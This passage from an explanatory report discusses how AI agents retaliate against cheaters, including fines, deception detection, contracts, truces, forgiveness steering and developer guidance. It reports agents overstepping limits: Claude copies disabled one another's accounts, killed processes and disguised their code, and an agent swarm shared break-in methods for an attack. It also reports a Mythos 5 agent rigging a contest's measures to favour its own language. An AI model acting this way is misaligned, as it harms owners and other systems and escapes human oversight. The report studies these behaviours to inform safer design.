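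| Onlookers increase retaliation | Fines are no higher when exploiters can see all of them |
| Varied partners make retaliation less excessive | Agents trained with many kinds of partner fine as heavily as agents trained with copies |

When tracing is poor, the size of any increase in fines also matters. If fines rose to about 4 and stayed there, the agents would have learned only to deter, whereas a rise to 12 would make them excessive by both standards. If fines stayed close to the deterrent minimum in all eight kinds of training, pressure from exploiters alone would not be enough to produce excessive retaliation, at least in this market.

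Researchers could also move agents from one market to another. If an agent trained without an enforcer still imposes heavy fines when it can complain to one instead, it would resemble the Southern settlers' descendants, whose norms outlasted the conditions that made them useful.

Another test would help separate vengefulness from calculation by having the supplier fail in an announced final round, when a fine can no longer protect the buyer. An agent that still fines the supplier may be vengeful, or it may not have understood that the game is ending, which many models fail to take into account. If it stops making its own deliveries in that round because nobody can punish it any more, but still pays to fine the supplier, it probably understood that the game was ending.

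Even if the result is clear, a model may recognize the market as a test, as Tilli warns about games in general, and restraint with fines might not carry over to false reviews or broken contracts. The researchers could give the same agents the same choices, framed as late deliveries and disputed invoices, without mentioning a game.

### Checking, leaving and contracts

An agent's best protection against a cheater is often to disbelieve them. This does not harm anyone who is honest, but current models are not especially good at it. *Under the Influence* (2026) gave agents advice from a sometimes malicious advisor in three kinds of task, including navigating websites and merging code. The models averaged between 67% and 74% on their own, and malicious advice lowered their performance significantly.

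Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested whether its Claude models could work out who was lying. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using partly overlapping reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent was not warned that any scout might lie. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the mid-sized Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, stayed near 85%.

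General suspicion would not be a good substitute for this skill. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong one, and each agent also had facts of its own that the group needed to choose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent that distrusts everyone who disagrees with the majority would do badly on this test, which requires judging particular sources.

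Once an agent knows who cheated, it can leave. The offender loses little if he can easily find another partner, and so does the victim if she can. But where partners are scarce, leaving for good is the same as grim trigger. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperation earns each player 2 a round and each round has a 10% chance of being the last, the players can expect nine more rounds, worth 18 to each of them. A victim who leaves for good over one defection takes 18 from an offender who has no other partner, six times the harm he did, and loses 18 herself if she has no other partner either. Missing a single round would have taken only 2 from him, which is already enough to deter him.

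Leaving has the opposite weakness in a large anonymous market. An offender who can replace the victim immediately loses nothing, so leaving protects the victim but doesn't deter the offender from cheating the next agent. It deters only if other agents learn about the cheating and avoid the offender too, and the offender can get around that by returning under a new name.

Contracts can deter cheating without this guesswork. In the experimental market, a supplier could leave a deposit of 3 that goes to the buyer if the order doesn't arrive. A supplier who cheats then loses 2 overall, and the buyer gets back what the order was worth. Deposits also make accidents less damaging than fines do. If one order in twenty fails, an honest supplier forfeits 0.15 per order on average, but the buyers receive that money. A fine of 3 destroys the 3 and costs the buyer another 1. The Cooperative AI Foundation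 cites research by Haupt and colleagues in which formal contracts eased conflicts of this kind among agents trained by reinforcement learning.

The weak point of a contract is deciding whether its terms were met. A program can check that a payment arrived more easily than it can check that a translation is good. Letting the supplier decide leaves the buyer unprotected, while a buyer who decides can keep the deposit by claiming that the work was poor. Contracts therefore work best for simple deliveries, and disputes over quality still need a judge both sides trust.

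### Complaints and truces

Agents seldom have an authority they can complain to. Anthropic writes that they enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". They also might not complain if they could. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of agents that shared ways of breaking into systems on a message board and used them in an attack. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm. These agents were taking part in the attack, and an agent that was being cheated might behave differently, but developers can't assume that agents will turn to an authority unless they are trained to.

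In one Anthropic experiment, three copies of a Claude model came into conflict even though none had cheated. Each had to translate the same server software into a different programming language, and at first none knew the others existed. Each copy's work overwrote the others', and all the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that kept killing the others' processes, and disguised their own code as a competitor's.

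Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both older models, most conflicts either ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. In the successful cases, the agents recognized that the others were following different instructions, apologized, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

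The retaliation here was excessive because the agents held a mistaken belief, and Tilli's list of properties would help to separate this cause from others. Making these agents more forgiving would have helped less than getting them to ask, before they retaliated, why their work kept disappearing. Greater ability alone did not solve the problem, since Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out first and made peace afterwards. Agents that act this quickly can do damage during a lockout that a truce an hour later doesn't undo.

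A truce can also leave an agent's owner worse off. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and adopt whichever language performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. It won, and the losing agents gave up the tasks their owners had set them. If the agents had belonged to rival companies, two of the companies might reasonably have felt cheated, although no agent had broken a rule. An agent that readily agrees to truces needs to check the terms, and probably to ask its owner before giving up its main task.

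Apologies carry a similar risk, since an agent can apologize and then defect again. Ufeoshi and colleagues checked whether a model's next move was consistent with the reason it gave for apologizing, rather than trying to determine whether it was sincere. An agent can limit the risk in a similar way, by cooperating once after an apology and watching the other agent's next move. It loses one more round if the apology was false, and the conflict ends if it was sincere. For larger sums, it could ask for compensation first.

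None of these methods makes retaliation unnecessary in every case. Checking fails against a partner who has only just turned dishonest, leaving fails when there is no one else to deal with, and contracts and complaints need institutions that agents mostly lack. But each time these methods prevent or settle an offence, the agent has one fewer occasion to retaliate too harshly.

### Steering forgiveness inside the model

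Developers might also try to adjust an agent's forgiveness directly. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can change the model's behavior by adding a fixed list of numbers to these activations. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) did this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model.

Sun and Zhang had the model answer 50 questions under ten instructions, five that encouraged forgiveness and five that discouraged it. GPT-4.1-mini rated how forgiving each answer was, and they kept the pairs with a clear contrast. They then subtracted the average activations of the unforgiving answers from those of the forgiving ones, which gave a direction that should correspond to forgiveness. To steer the model, they multiplied this direction by a coefficient between −3 and 3 and added the result to the activations in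 layer 20 of 28.

The method worked well for generosity. When the model had $100 to share with a stranger, it gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 with a generosity coefficient of 3.

Sun and Zhang tested the effect of steering on forgiveness in eight situations, most of which involved a partner who had behaved badly. When they steered the model towards forgiveness, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving in all eight, but the model's choices became less forgiving in three of the games. In one, the model had lost its investment to a partner and had to decide how much to entrust to him next. The more Sun and Zhang steered it towards forgiveness, the more it wrote about carefully rebuilding trust, and the more often it sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, its answers tended to express sympathy for the partner's difficulties and focus on what it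 could gain by investing.

In the most relevant game, a partner had taken $15 more than his share, and the model could retaliate by paying $5 to make him lose $15, the same amount as the harm. Here too, steering towards forgiveness made the model's choices less forgiving. A developer who relied on the ratings would have thought the agent had become milder when it had become more punitive.

In the third game, less forgiveness may have been the right choice. The model had to choose between a partner who had returned a fair share in eight of his last ten games and one who had done so in two. Choosing the more reliable partner counts as unforgiving, but an owner would want the model to do it, and it protects against exploitation without requiring punishment.

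Steering away from forgiveness had inconsistent effects, and in some versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma it raised the ratings. Sun and Zhang suggest that a trait and its opposite may not lie on a single line inside the model. They also built a separate direction for expecting others to be forgiving, which changed the model's predictions about other agents more than the original direction did. If an agent retaliates because it expects others to behave badly, a developer might be able to correct that expectation without making the agent more lenient towards real cheats.

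The study tested one small, old model on isolated decisions, so forgiving someone never had consequences for the model. GPT-4.1-mini both selected the training examples and rated the results, so any bias it had could affect both. Strong steering also made the model less coherent, which limits how strongly developers can steer it. Later models may respond better, but until someone shows that they do, a developer who steers for forgiveness should check what the agent does, including how much it takes from an offender, as well as how its answers sound.

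### Current guidance from developers

Developers also tell their models in writing how to treat others. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be courteous to other AI agents as long as they are courteous too. Claude doesn't have to follow their instructions, and may treat them with suspicion if they are clearly adversarial or clearly mean harm. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude, though some specialized models don't fully fit it.

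This guidance suggests that an agent should protect itself without retaliating. A suspicious agent can check claims, refuse offers and leave without harming anyone. The agents that sabotaged one another's software would also have benefited from following the condition that hostility must be clear. Honesty rules out posting a false review as revenge. But the passage on other agents doesn't address penalties, so Claude can't use it to decide how much to withhold from a supplier that has cheated its owner, or for how long.

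OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganizes the company's guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm. These two can conflict when an agent's user wants revenge. For example, a customer who lost $50 to a dishonest seller might tell an agent to make the seller regret it. The agent would then have to decide whether to request a refund, report the fraud or try to ruin the seller's business.
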